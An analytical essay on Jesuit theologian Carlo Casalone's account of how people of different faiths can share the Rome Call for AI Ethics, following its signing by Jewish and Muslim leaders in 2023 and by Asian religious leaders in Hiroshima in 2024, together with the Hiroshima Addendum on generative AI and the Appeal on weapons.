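# Carlo Casalone SJ and the extension of the Rome Call for AI Ethics to other religions and to Asia

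## Casalone's explanation of how different beliefs can share the Rome Call

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short, voluntary statement of six principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's academic body for the ethics of life and medicine, launched it in Rome on 28 February 2020. Five people signed it that day: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice-president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for technological innovation. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it at the Vatican on 10 January 2023, at an event the Rome Call (2023) website presents as an "Abrahamic commitment". On 10 July 2024, Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders signed it in Hiroshima, according to the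 Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024).

The Rome Call began with one church body, two American companies, a UN agency and a government, but it had to make sense to people who share neither a scripture nor an understanding of what a human being is. In 2020, when the only religious body among the signatories was Catholic, Carlo Casalone, a Jesuit priest and moral theologian who works at the Academy, explained how it could.

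### Casalone, the Academy and what he has written

The Academy was founded on 11 February 1994. In *Humana communitas* (2019), a letter marking its 25th anniversary, Pope Francis urged it to study the new technologies more systematically, and its next two annual conferences dealt with robots and then AI. Paglia had already said in 2017 that fidelity to Church teaching did not stop the Academy from joining initiatives with people who do not share Catholic belief (Catholic News Agency, *What is the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life*).

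Casalone's *Curriculum vitae* of February 2023 lists a medical degree from the University of Milan, a research post at the city's Sacco hospital, and then a doctorate in theology from the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, where he now teaches. He sat on the ethics committee of Milan's National Cancer Institute from 1998 to 2004. He has belonged to the Academy's scientific section since 2017 and was coordinating it by 2021.

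His main text on the Rome Call is an essay, *Una ricerca etica condivisa nell'era digitale* ("Shared ethical research in the digital age"), which the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica published in 2020. He also co-wrote the article that the Academy's experts placed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May of that year, *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era* (2020), with Edoardo Sinibaldi, Chris Gastmans and five others. A Vatican News summary of the article, which Catholic Focus reposted, mentions a closing wish for stronger dialogue between religious denominations. That is an early sign of where the project was heading, though eight people signed it and nobody can assign the wish to Casalone in particular. (The same summary counts the European Parliament among the Call's signatories. Casalone has its president, David Sassoli, attending and expressing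 interest, which is a different thing.)

A third text is a policy brief for the G20 governments by Casalone, Floridi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Centric AI*. Renzo Pegoraro, who co-wrote both the article and the brief, is now the Academy's president, according to the Holy See's *Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* page.

No signed comment by Casalone on the 2023 or 2024 signing has been found. The Pontifical Gregorian University's *Principali pubblicazioni*, a list of his work that runs into 2025, includes no title about either. An unsigned item in La Civiltà Cattolica in January 2023 credits him with the description of the Call's three parts and reuses other sentences of his without credit, but the rest of it is not his. In an undated interview, Otheo's *Moraaltheoloog Carlo Casalone*, he discusses a working visit to Japan for the Academy in connection with robots that keep old people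 company, but he does not mention the signings. Applying his 2020 explanation to the later signatures is therefore a reasonable inference, but he has not publicly drawn it himself.

### Three parts and six principles

Experts from several disciplines drafted the Call, and Casalone describes its three parts. The part on ethics treats the values behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the framework any sound technology needs, and stresses inclusion, the good of humanity and of each person, and care for the planet. The part on education calls for equal access to the new tools for the young and lifelong learning for people at risk of being left behind. It also covers the formation of conscience, including the motives that lead someone to make personal sacrifices in working for the community. The part on law is about turning the principles into effective regulation through ethics "by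 design", meaning ethical review at every stage of a technology's production, from the start.

The six principles, in his summary, are these:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must, in principle, be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit and has the best possible conditions to develop.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must proceed responsibly and transparently.
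- **Impartiality:** they must neither create bias nor act on it, and so must safeguard fairness and human dignity.
- **Reliability:** AI systems must work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** AI systems must protect their users and respect their privacy.

Nothing in this list mentions God, scripture or the Church. The organisers also deliberately kept the Call off the Vatican's own website. Ciucci (2026), in *Il dialogo interreligioso alla prova dell'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that the Academy invited the leaders of other religions to join an open text, not to sign a Catholic document. He considers this detail decisive. Andrea Ciucci is the Academy's chancellor and so is judging his own project, but his view fits Casalone's earlier remark that the text belongs to everyone who commits to it.

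### Agreement at an intermediate level

The argument about belief takes up only four sentences of Casalone's essay, and they are dense enough to need unpacking.

Casalone starts with the practical difficulty that the drafters came from different backgrounds and had to listen to one another, find common points of reference, and agree on language that everyone could understand and accept. Human rights provided content, since the vocabulary of rights already includes much of what one would want to demand of an AI system, such as fair treatment, privacy, and respect for the person. They also provided an example of how people can converge "at an intermediate level".

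Casalone treats rights as intermediate between detailed legal rules and the foundational accounts that religions and philosophies give of what a human being is and why a human being matters. He concedes that rights depend on presuppositions about the human being, but claims that worldviews with different cultural and religious roots can still agree on them. To give an example that is not Casalone's, a Christian may oppose a biased hiring algorithm because God made every applicant in his image, while an atheist may oppose it because each applicant has a life to lead and an equal claim to a fair chance. They can write a rule against such algorithms together even though they disagree about nearly everything that lies behind it.

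Casalone adds that rights do not go into legal norms that are too detailed or particular. The agreement is possible partly because it leaves such details open. Two governments can both affirm privacy while one lets a phone company keep location records for a month and the other for two years. If the drafters had tried to set a single limit, they would have lost someone's support.

Casalone offers little evidence that religions converge in this way. A footnote cites one book on the governance of science in Europe, India and China and another on religious perspectives on bioethics and human rights, so he plainly had traditions beyond Christianity in view, but he works through no example from any of them. The main text describes a convergence among the Call's principles, the documents of various European Union bodies, and large American companies. He says nobody could have taken this agreement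 for granted, but it is little evidence of what a Buddhist or a Muslim would make of the reasoning. In 2020 no leader of another religion had yet signed the Call.

Pope Francis made a similar point in *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2020), an address that Paglia read out on his behalf on the day of the launch. *Humanity, ethics must be at center of AI technology, Pope Francis says* (Arocho Esteves, 2020) quotes the English version: "human rights represent an important point of convergence in the search for common ground." The Italian text, which Ciucci quotes, places this convergence in the encounter between different visions of the world. Casalone's essay cites the address repeatedly but not this line, although his own wording is very close to it. He adds a reason why people with different foundations can share this common ground, and he identifies its limits.

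The address also happens to illustrate Casalone's idea. As Ciucci observes, Francis framed the ethics of algorithms in terms of both human rights and the Church's social teaching, with its principles of dignity, justice, subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the smallest competent body) and solidarity. Catholics can therefore accept the shared norm for their own reasons, and others can accept it without adopting those reasons.

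Casalone may not be the only author of the argument. Paglia published the human-rights passage almost word for word under his own name in *Tecnologie digitali ed etica* (2021). Casalone's version came out first, but it is safest to read it as a position the Academy's leadership shared.

### Does the agreement survive when the reasons differ?

In the Otheo interview, Casalone remarks that opponents and supporters of euthanasia both appeal to human dignity. For some people, dignity means exercising autonomy, and freedom means self-determination. Casalone thinks this view leaves out relationships, because a person's choices always affect others. He fears that a wider legal freedom to die would put pressure on frail people who already feel they are a burden. Both camps could sincerely sign a statement demanding respect for dignity at the end of life and still vote in opposite ways on a euthanasia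 bill.

This is a serious problem for any agreement that sets justifications aside. People's different reasons for accepting a norm don't matter in easy cases, where they all lead to the same answer, but in hard cases people go back to those reasons to work out what the norm requires, and they reach different answers.

Casalone tells Otheo that law and morality are related but do not coincide, and that this matters in plural, democratic societies. The subject is contentious, and Catholic News Agency reports that more than 50 organisations attacked an article he wrote on assisted suicide, which the agency characterised as supporting legalisation. He also describes a small lexicon of end-of-life terms that the Academy published in 2024. The Academy is preparing separate editions for different languages because laws differ from country to country, and an English edition is difficult because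 English-speaking countries have such different contexts. Eleven religions will probably need a good deal of local interpretation for six principles on AI, since even one church needs several editions of a booklet on its own teaching.

In Japan, Casalone saw robots that hold conversations with lonely old people. He says that as Christians "we" would first ask for more human contact, but he grants that the robots have an effect and that the old people really do talk to them. He accepts them as a supplement to human company, not a replacement. Someone from another tradition might accept a larger role for the robots, or see less need to limit it. The Call's principles would not settle this disagreement, since a companion robot can be explainable, reliable and unbiased, and protect private data, while still replacing a daughter's visit. Paglia similarly asks whether hospital patients will be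 able to choose a human nurse and give up some efficiency, or will have to take the robot or go without.

Differences in belief probably do not affect all six principles equally. People need very little shared philosophy to agree that a diagnostic system should work dependably or that a company should not leak medical records. Inclusion is harder to agree on, because it means giving everyone the best conditions in which to "develop", and religions and philosophies disagree about what counts as human development. Impartiality lies somewhere in between. Most traditions can condemn the same crude cases of bias, but the principle also refers to human dignity, which people on opposite sides of the euthanasia debate sincerely interpret in very different ways.

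Casalone and colleagues faced the same problem a year after the essay, this time with states instead of religions. They again propose human rights as a shared framework, but warn that differences in values and priorities may lead states to implement it in significantly different ways. They also admit some divergence over what "human-centric AI" means in practice. They suggest that all states define a standard glossary together and use common indicators of progress, with each state free to set its own targets. One sample indicator for transparency is whether a government publicly shares the data it used to train its algorithms. This approach would help with transparency, which is more or less measurable, but a glossary seems unlikely to help with dignity, because the parties already know each other's definitions and reject them.

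Paglia also warns that a narrow approach would end in an abstract and generic appeal to rights, dignity and the principles of Catholic social teaching. Those principles, he writes, need an interpretation precise enough that a business ethics centred on profit cannot exploit them. He is right, but his point is in tension with the passage on human rights a few pages later in the same article. The loose wording that lets a rabbi, a bishop and a software company sign the same text also lets the company decide for itself what it has promised. More precise wording would take away some of that freedom, but it might also lead some of the believers to leave.

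On balance, a modest version of Casalone's claim holds. People who justify a norm differently can still agree on it, sign it sincerely, and act together against the abuses that all their traditions condemn. But they cannot expect the norm alone to decide disputed cases, and Casalone's own examples are the best evidence of this.

### Why users and designers are not enough

The principles leave a lot open to interpretation, and Casalone thinks neither the people who use AI nor the people who build it can interpret them adequately on their own.

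His doubts about users follow from his view of digital technology. He opens the essay with Cambridge Analytica, the firm that extracted data from millions of Facebook profiles and used it to influence voters, and with the apps that tracked people's movements in China and South Korea during the Covid-19 pandemic. He argues that such systems have become part of ordinary life, rather than tools people pick up for a task and put down again, and that they shape how people think and relate to one another while people barely notice. Most people who leave data behind do not know they are doing so, and a few private companies hold the accumulated data. Teaching someone to use an app properly is worthwhile, but it does not change the fact that the company knows nearly everything about a user who knows nothing about it.

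Trusting the moral sensitivity of designers also fails because responsibility is spread across many people. Casalone argues that only human beings act morally in the strict sense, because only they can question the criteria by which they decide. A machine's behaviour comes from its programming, even when nobody can fully predict the results. But human acts now involve automatic calculation at so many points that, as Francis says in a passage Casalone quotes, it becomes harder to understand what the act is, foresee its effects and say who is responsible for it. A conscientious engineer controls only one stage, while others handle research, production, distribution and use, and harm can arise from the way these stages fit together.

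He therefore wants ethical scrutiny to cover the whole chain, and "intermediate social bodies", organisations that stand between the individual and the state, to represent users' ethical concerns at every stage. Paglia states the political reason more openly. He wants neither a totalitarian state nor a technocratic free market to have control.

The proposal is attractive but lacks detail. Casalone's one example is Engineers Without Borders, which uses its manifesto to ask engineers to take responsibility for the social side of their work and universities to teach them about it. That is a good idea, but the organisation is made up of engineers, and training engineers better is a way of improving designers' consciences, which he has just said is not enough. He does not say who would speak for users. Religious communities seem to fit his description fairly well, since they have members everywhere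 and belong to neither the state nor the industry, but he does not make the connection.

### Algorethics and the example of bioethics

This new field is called *algoretica*, or algorethics, and it means developing algorithms ethically from the design stage on. Casalone credits the word to a 2018 book by Paolo Benanti. Francis used it in his 2020 address, where he called algorethics a bridge by which principles can enter concretely into digital technologies.

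Casalone ends his essay by comparing algorethics with bioethics, which was also a neologism. The word "bioethics" became popular through V. R. Potter's 1971 book *Bioethics: Bridge to the Future* and now names a fairly well-defined field of study. In both cases, he says, the ethical questions came from people doing the work, who were geneticists and doctors then and are data and computer scientists now. He adds that biotechnology and computing have now begun to merge, as algorithms help plan interventions on the genome and engineers borrow ideas from the brain, so bioethics and algorethics should work together.

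The comparison with bioethics suits Casalone, who trained as a doctor and sat on a hospital ethics committee, and it gives his case some support. Bioethics shows that an awkward new word can grow into a discipline. The comparison also suggests that in 2020 algorethics still lacked institutions with a regular say over practice. The G20 brief by Casalone and colleagues partly fills this gap by recommending independent, interdisciplinary AI ethics committees in each government and at G20 level.

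Ciucci takes a less favourable view of ethics in older fields of research. He writes that it has largely shrunk to a debate inside ethics committees, where they exist, whereas companies, politicians and ordinary people now discuss the ethics of AI. He says religions helped bring this about. If he is right, committees modelled on those in medicine would give algorethics more authority over practice, but could move the discussion back out of public view.

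## The Jewish and Muslim signatures of January 2023

Casalone's argument had its first real test on 10 January 2023, when a rabbi and a sheikh signed the Rome Call at the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican. According to the official press release, the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics* (2023), the foundation promoted the event with the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's Commission for Interfaith Relations and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. Pope Francis had set up the foundation in April 2021 as an arm of the Academy. The Islamic jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah founded the Forum in 2014 under the patronage of the Emirati foreign minister.

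### Who signed

Archbishop Paglia, who had already signed in 2020, signed again for the Academy. Eliezer Simha Weisz signed as a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. La Civiltà Cattolica names the Muslim signer as Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, the Forum's secretary general, while Ciucci names Abdallah bin Bayyah, the Forum's president, who also chairs the Emirates' fatwa council.

Al Mahfoudh signed in person. A photograph in Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023) shows him with Paglia and Weisz just after the signing, and according to the press release he attended "on behalf of" Abdallah, who sent a video message. The confusion probably goes back to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics* (2023), a notice issued three days earlier, when the organisers still expected Abdallah to attend. Francis's address also greets Abdallah by name. Ciucci's version is therefore defensible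 about whom the signature represented, but wrong about who was present.

Brad Smith of Microsoft attended in person. IBM sent Darío Gil, its director of research, and the FAO sent its chief economist, Maximo Torero Cullen. After an audience with the pope, the three men confirmed their organisations' commitment to the Call. The press release mentions nobody from the Italian government.

The Rome Call website attributes a second text from that day, a joint declaration, to representatives of the three promoting organisations. Catholic News Service reports that they called voluntary regulation "insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress" and wanted international rules on transparency and compliance. They gave priority to two principles, "Do no harm" and "Leave no one behind". Declaring voluntary regulation insufficient on the day of signing a voluntary text is a little odd,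 but the Call has a part on law, so the signers may have seen it as preparation for binding rules.

### An open text, signed inside the Vatican

According to Ciucci, several people suggested approaching other religions, which the Academy had not planned to do. They reasoned that the Holy See had recognized the ethical question early, that the technology would affect everyone, and that religions could spread and enrich the discussion. The Call was open to new signatories, so the Academy invited religious leaders to join, always with the first signatories present.

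The name "Rome Call" helped make the document acceptable to other religions. An organiser interviewed in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says they chose it over "Vatican Call" because they wanted something non-denominational that could be "minimally acceptable to everyone". The 2020 ceremony was also held just outside the Vatican, on the Via della Conciliazione in Italy, though the organiser admits that this was partly for convenience.

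The distinction is real but thin. *Abrahamic religions in favor of human-centered technology* (Tridente, 2023) reports that the Call went to the Vatican's Secretariat of State for approval, and that its promoters presented it to journalists at the Holy See Press Office. The rabbi and the sheikh signed it on Vatican territory and then went to see the pope. Nobody asked them to accept Catholic teaching, which matters most, but the Catholic Church was plainly their host.

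Ciucci defends the method on other grounds. He thinks that people who insist on a common view of fundamental principles before they cooperate end up unable to work together even on specific points. This is close to Casalone's intermediate-level agreement, and Ciucci treats the signings as evidence that the method works. He does not discuss one drawback, which is that new signatories join a finished text. Experts had settled the six principles three years before the Jewish and Muslim leaders signed. The new partners could add something in the joint declaration, and they added a demand for regulation.

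### The rabbi's reasons

Weisz gave two kinds of reason, and commentators have tended to choose the one they prefer. Ciucci quotes him on how Jewish ethics allows "a permissive and positive attitude to scientific innovation", since part of the purpose of human beings is to improve the world God entrusted to them. In the press release, Weisz even applies a blessing to human inventiveness, including AI. The blessing thanks God for giving some of his glory to flesh and blood. But he adds that human creativity must stay in tension with moral guidance from the Creator, without which humanity faces an existential danger.

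Weisz illustrated the danger with the golem, a clay giant in Jewish folklore brought to life by a fragment of mystical text. In one version, as Catholic News Service retells his speech, someone makes the golem to protect a local community and it runs amok. Weisz pointed out that in every golem story somebody eventually has to destroy or dismantle the creature. He concluded that people may accept an invention's risks if there are adequate safeguards against serious harm.

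Weisz gives the golem more prominence than Ciucci, who mentions it in a footnote. In *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (2026), a Times of Israel blog post about his Vatican discussions, Weisz recalls opening with the golem of the Maharal, a sixteenth-century rabbi of Prague. The post's title suggests that he also has doubts about algorethics, the idea that the 2023 event promoted. According to the listing for *Do AI rabbis dream of electric herring*, from the Jewish podcast Not In Heaven, he urged the Church to think of AI less as the Tower of Babel and more as the golem. The builders of Babel are usually blamed for their pride, so the project itself is seen as wrong, whereas the golem's maker has a good purpose but loses control of what he has made. Someone who starts from the golem can therefore approve of building AI and still want a reliable way to switch it off.

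Not every Jewish speaker put the danger first. At the same conference, Rabbi David Rosen suggested that technology should be religion's partner, an idea he himself called potentially "heretical", according to Jewish News' *Senior rabbi tells Vatican*.

### The sheikh's reasons and the pope's

In his video message, Bin Bayyah cited the Qur'anic prayer "My Lord, increase me in knowledge" and explained that it covers worldly as well as religious learning. He argued that religion had stimulated invention rather than hindered it. But he also said that laws and regulators must prevent harm to individuals and societies, which includes restraining the desire for wealth when people pursue it at others' expense "under the pretext of development and discovery". The same rule protects researchers from interference as long as their work harms nobody.

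His wording about harm and the "reciprocation of harm" echoes a saying of the Prophet that Muslim jurists use as a legal maxim. "Do no harm" in the joint declaration, which secular readers may associate with medical ethics, also has a long history in Islamic law.

Bin Bayyah has kept returning to the subject, including at a seminar in Dubai in October 2025. According to Gulf Today's *UAE Council for Fatwa chairman seeks global ethical framework for artificial intelligence* (2025), he said there that human beings differ from other things in both their capacity for knowledge and their awareness of what it is for. Weisz had made a similar point in Rome, where he said that "intelligence doesn't make the human being" and traced human dignity to the divine image.

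In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call"*, Francis (2023) said that fraternity among all people is the precondition for technological development that serves justice and peace. He also repeated his 2020 sentence about human rights to an audience that now included the Jewish and Muslim delegations.

The three men reached the same principles from a blessing, a verse of the Qur'an and an idea of universal brotherhood, much as Casalone had said people could. But this was a fairly easy case, because all three believe in one God who created human beings and gave them a special dignity, so they also agree on a good deal above the intermediate level.

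They also spoke about AI in general and did not go through the Call principle by principle. A later Muslim signatory, I.M.A.M., did so. It is an American organisation in the Shia tradition and joined on 20 January 2026. Its *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2026) connects transparency with truthfulness, impartiality with justice, and privacy with dignity and the duty to prevent harm. It describes these values as expressed in religious language but "fundamentally human". The paper provides the kind of example that Casalone's essay lacked, but its reasons are brief, and a secular ethicist could accept most of them unchanged.

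### An algorithm and an asylum claim

Francis called it "not acceptable" that "the decision about someone's life and future be entrusted to an algorithm", and his one concrete example was asylum seekers. The Italian original, in the Holy See Press Office's *Udienza ai partecipanti all'Incontro "Rome Call"* (2023), refers more precisely to their asylum applications.

Tridente reports that migration offices in some European countries, including Germany, already use algorithmic tools, and that AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights, two organisations that scrutinise such systems, have criticised the tools. Glatz (2023), in *Artificial intelligence must not hurt the most vulnerable, pope says*, mentions iris and fingerprint recognition and programs that collect people's data to screen, track or locate them.

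Suppose a woman flees a war without a passport. The migration office records her voice, and a program estimates from her accent whether she comes from the region she names. Another program searches her phone for records of where she has been. A third combines these results with the outcomes of earlier cases and gives her claim a credibility score of 31 out of 100. The office's threshold is 40, so the system rejects her claim and prints the refusal letter.

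All six principles of the Rome Call apply. Transparency requires the office to be able to explain the 31. Reliability matters because an accent program that is wrong about one speaker in twenty will assign 500 people in every 10,000 to the wrong place. If officials in earlier cases distrusted people from her region, the system may have learned the same bias, which would be a failure of impartiality. Inclusion covers applicants the designers forgot, such as people who have no phone or speak a rare dialect. Her phone also contains the names of relatives who are still in danger, so privacy could be a matter of life and death. On responsibility, La Civiltà Cattolica insists that a human being must answer for the result of an algorithmic decision, so the office and its supplier cannot just blame each other.

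The three religions can reject this refusal together, each for its own reasons. Weisz wanted controls that keep human life and autonomy from ever being at risk. Bin Bayyah's rule against harm applies directly, since a wrong refusal may send the woman back to be killed. Francis said that how people treat the last and least shows how much they value all human life.

Suppose the office fixes the faults, so that the score comes with a clear explanation, the system makes fewer errors than human officials, the data stay secure, and a named director answers for every refusal. The six principles do not seem to clearly forbid the system from continuing to decide alone. Francis would still object, because he opposed entrusting the decision to an algorithm at all. On this point he asks for more than the Call does. Paolo Benanti's keynote that morning offers some support for Francis's position. Benanti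 argued that algorithms work on numerical values and ethics on moral ones, and that although people need a language to translate between the two, the human being remains "the true expert and bearer of values". The test in international refugee law, a "well-founded fear" of persecution, is hard to express as a number.

The case is harder when the office puts an official back in charge. He has forty files to get through before the evening. He opens the woman's file, sees the 31, reads for four minutes and confirms the refusal. Formally, at least, a human being has decided. Francis had described this mixture of human will and automatic calculation in his 2020 address, so his 2023 rule depends on a distinction he had already found hard to make.

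The office could hide the score until the official has written down his own view. It could make him justify every refusal that follows the machine's advice, or use the software only to speed up approvals, so that it never counts against an applicant. These policies would produce very different results for the woman, and the Call's principles are too general to show which to choose. Differences of belief would explain little of the disagreement over the choice, since two Catholic officials could argue about hiding the score as fiercely as a Catholic and a Muslim could.

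### A complaint about the Virgin Mary

The Muslim scholar Muzaffar Iqbal responded to the signing in "AI Is Calling from Rome, Once Again" (*Theology and Science*, 2023). According to Ciucci's summary, Iqbal credits the Holy See with prompting Islam to reflect on AI and does not object to the three religions' cooperation. He criticises only the papal address's closing reference to Mary, which he considers unjustified in an interreligious setting.

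The 2023 address does not mention Mary in either the Italian or the English, and Francis ends it by asking God to bless everyone present. The 2020 address, however, closes with "May the Blessed Virgin assist you". The complaint as Ciucci reports it therefore fits the launch of the Call and not the Abrahamic signing. If Iqbal meant the earlier speech, his objection is somewhat weaker, because Francis wrote that speech for his own Academy's assembly, before any other religion had been asked to sign.

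Except for the dropped sentence about Mary, the two endings are nearly the same. Both include a blessing, a wish for serenity, peace and "a spirit of cooperation", and a request for prayers. Nobody at the Vatican appears to have explained the change, but it looks like a deliberate courtesy to the guests and suggests that someone there had seen the problem Iqbal describes.

Another line in the 2023 address deserves the criticism more. Francis said that the Jewish and Islamic delegations were looking at AI with a perspective "inspired by the words of the Encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*", his own 2020 letter on human fraternity. He was crediting his guests' views to a Catholic document, although the organisers had taken great care not to ask them to sign one. A more generous reading is possible, since the encyclical draws on a declaration that Francis signed with the Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Abu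 Dhabi in 2019, but the reasons that Weisz and bin Bayyah gave in the press release came from a Jewish blessing and the Qur'an. Each spoke from his own tradition without suggesting that the others shared his source, which is compatible with a common text.

The Archbishop of Canterbury added an Anglican signature in Rome on 30 April 2024, a few weeks before the ceremony in Japan that Paglia had originally announced for July 2023.

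## The Hiroshima meeting of July 2024 and the Asian religions

The Hiroshima meeting, titled "AI Ethics for Peace", took place on 9 and 10 July 2024. Three of the four organisers had been partners in Rome: the Academy, bin Bayyah's Forum and the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's interfaith commission. The new organiser was Religions for Peace Japan, the national committee of an international interfaith network. Ciucci credits it with bringing in the Asian leaders.

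According to AsiaNews' *Artificial intelligence and ethics* (2024), Paglia had told India's Latin-rite Catholic bishops about the plan that February. He said AI depends on Chinese and African minerals, Western ideas and Indian CEOs, so anyone who wants to regulate it has to bring very different cultures together.

The organisers chose Hiroshima because of the atomic bomb. The Holy See Press Office explained that no other city bears witness in the same way to the consequences of destructive technology and the need for lasting peace. The same could be said of Nagasaki. The city's mayor, Matsui (2024), added a more practical reason in his welcome letter. G7 leaders had met in Hiroshima the year before, and he expected the location to bring the event wider coverage.

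### Who came

The Holy See Press Office counted eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. It did not list all eleven religions, but for "the Eastern world" it named Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Baha'i faith, "and many other". Religions for Peace Japan posted its own version of the release, which leaves out Zoroastrianism and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Combining the two lists and adding Christianity, Judaism and Islam gives ten religions, one fewer than the official figure.

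The differences probably reflect the two audiences more than any disagreement about who attended. A Japanese organisation could hardly leave out Shinto, and AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) confirms that leaders of Shinto sects signed. Ciucci's list includes Zoroastrians, Sikhs and Confucians but not Shinto.

Not all the signers represented Asian religions. Rabbi Ari Berman, president of Yeshiva University in New York, travelled to Hiroshima to sign, according to Queens Jewish Link's *Multifaith alliance of global religious and technology leaders signals commitment*. The Sikh signer leads a community in Birmingham, England. Companies that had already joined did not need to sign again, and IBM describes its part as reaffirming its commitment.

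### Three texts

The leaders signed the Rome Call with its six principles unchanged. The meeting also produced two new texts. The Hiroshima Addendum, which Paolo Benanti presented on the first day, applies the principles to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The Hiroshima Appeal, which the four organisers presented on the second day, is about war and weapons.

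The Appeal and the supplementary document on generative AI are easy to confuse. Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) reports that Benanti presented the Appeal, but the official programme, Religions for Peace Japan's *平和のためのAI倫理* (2024), supports the Vatican's account. It schedules Benanti to speak for half an hour on the need for the supplementary document and sets aside ten minutes the next morning for adopting the Appeal, so the organisers had presumably settled the Appeal's wording beforehand.

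The Holy See Press Office announced in advance that the Addendum would become "an integral part" of the Call, but the programme mentions signatures only for the Call.

### What the Addendum asks about generative AI

The 2020 Rome Call predates ChatGPT by more than two years, and its six principles mostly concern systems that make or assist decisions. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* revisits those principles as they apply to AI-generated content.

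| Principle | Rome Call (2020) | Hiroshima Addendum (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must in principle be explainable | Each user must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider the needs of all human beings | The tools must respect different cultures, traditions and languages |
| Responsibility (renamed "accountability") | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently | Standards must certify the source and authenticity of digital content |
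| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Generated content must not perpetuate or amplify existing biases |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | Systems need special attention to reliability and robustness |
| Security and privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | The same, given the systems' "great power" |

Transparency changes the most. The 2020 text already says that people must know when they are interacting with a machine. That would not help a woman whose cousin forwards her a machine-generated recording of the mayor telling everyone to stay at home on polling day, because she is interacting with her cousin. She needs to know that a machine made the recording, and an explanation of how the voice model works would not tell her that.

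The new accountability clause deals with the same problem. It cites false information during the pandemic and in recent elections, and calls for a reliable way to trace the origin and history of images, video and audio. This is the most concrete demand in the Addendum. It is also narrower than the 2020 principle, which is still needed because knowing where an image or recording came from does not settle who must answer for the damage it did.

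The Call's language on inclusion refers to individuals and their development, while the Addendum's refers to humanity's "intangible" heritage. The new signers had an obvious interest in this, because a model trained mainly on English text may describe Methodist worship well but a Shinto rite inaccurately, even though it treats every user alike. It is unknown whether any Asian leader asked for the clause.

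The last two points, on reliability and privacy, add very little. By 2024 users knew well that chatbots invent facts and sources, but the reliability clause does not cover this. The privacy clause does not cover the personal data that developers use to train their models.

The 2020 principle of responsibility applied to people who design and deploy AI. Under the Addendum, developers, suppliers and users are all responsible, so someone who uses an app to fake a colleague's voice shares responsibility with the company that made it. They should also consider the technology's long-term environmental and social effects. Apart from its title, the Addendum does not mention Hiroshima, war or religious belief, and it still names basic human rights as a standard.

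### The Appeal, the pope and weapons

The Rome Call mentions international peace once, in a sentence about digital security, and does not mention weapons. The participants at the Hiroshima meeting addressed both subjects in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal*.

They begin with the atomic bomb, which they describe as the military use of a leading-edge technology of its time, and with what they learned from survivors. They link environmental destruction, inequality, discrimination and human rights violations to war, citing 56 current conflicts, the most since the Second World War. They are particularly worried about lethal autonomous weapons, such as air and sea drones that can attack without human judgement, and about the possibility that governments will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. They want the countries concerned and the United Nations to take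 the necessary steps as quickly as possible.

The Appeal ends with three demands:

- People must pursue peaceful means of resolving differences, so that all armed conflicts stop immediately.
- States must stop using weapons of mass destruction, especially nuclear weapons, and abolish them completely.
- The world must commit itself to using AI only for the good of humanity and avoid using it to harm or destroy life.

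The first demand does not name any war. The meeting took place nine months into the war in Gaza, and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate was one of the organisers. Ciucci told Religion News Service that it had not been easy to get Muslim and Jewish representatives to sit at one table. A text that named particular wars and blamed particular governments would probably have lost the support of some of them.

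Pope Francis was more specific about autonomous weapons. *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (Francis, 2024), a message that Paglia read aloud, called on states to reconsider the development and use of such weapons and "ultimately ban their use". It added, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Both lines, and the reasoning behind them, came from his speech to the G7 leaders a month earlier. He argued that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, while a human being can also decide, which takes practical wisdom. Human dignity, he said, depends on keeping proper human control over the machine's choices.

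The Appeal does not explicitly ask for a ban on autonomous weapons, but its third demand goes further than the pope's rule in one respect. If a program picks out a house as a target and an officer studies the evidence carefully before ordering the strike, a human being has made the decision, so the pope's sentence arguably permits it. The Appeal seems to rule out the strike, because the army has used AI to destroy life. But a defence ministry would reply that its strikes protect people and therefore serve the good of humanity, and nothing in the Appeal answers that argument.

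### From human rights to the Golden Rule

The Call's section on ethics opens with the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Casalone had also looked to rights for common ground. The Appeal gives the same commitment a different basis, the Golden Rule: "what you do not want done to yourself, do not do to others". The leaders write that their faiths support the commitment through this teaching, which many religions share, including religions with long traditions in Asia.

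The posted English text uses that wording, and the Japanese text, Religions for Peace Japan's *平和のための AI倫理 広島アピール* (2024), also states the rule as a prohibition. Ciucci quotes the same passage with a positive ending, "to seek for others that which one seeks for oneself". He took his quotations from the event's video recording, so there may have been two versions, but nobody appears to have explained the difference. Confucius gives the negative form in the *Analects*, and Jesus gives a positive one in the Gospel of Matthew.

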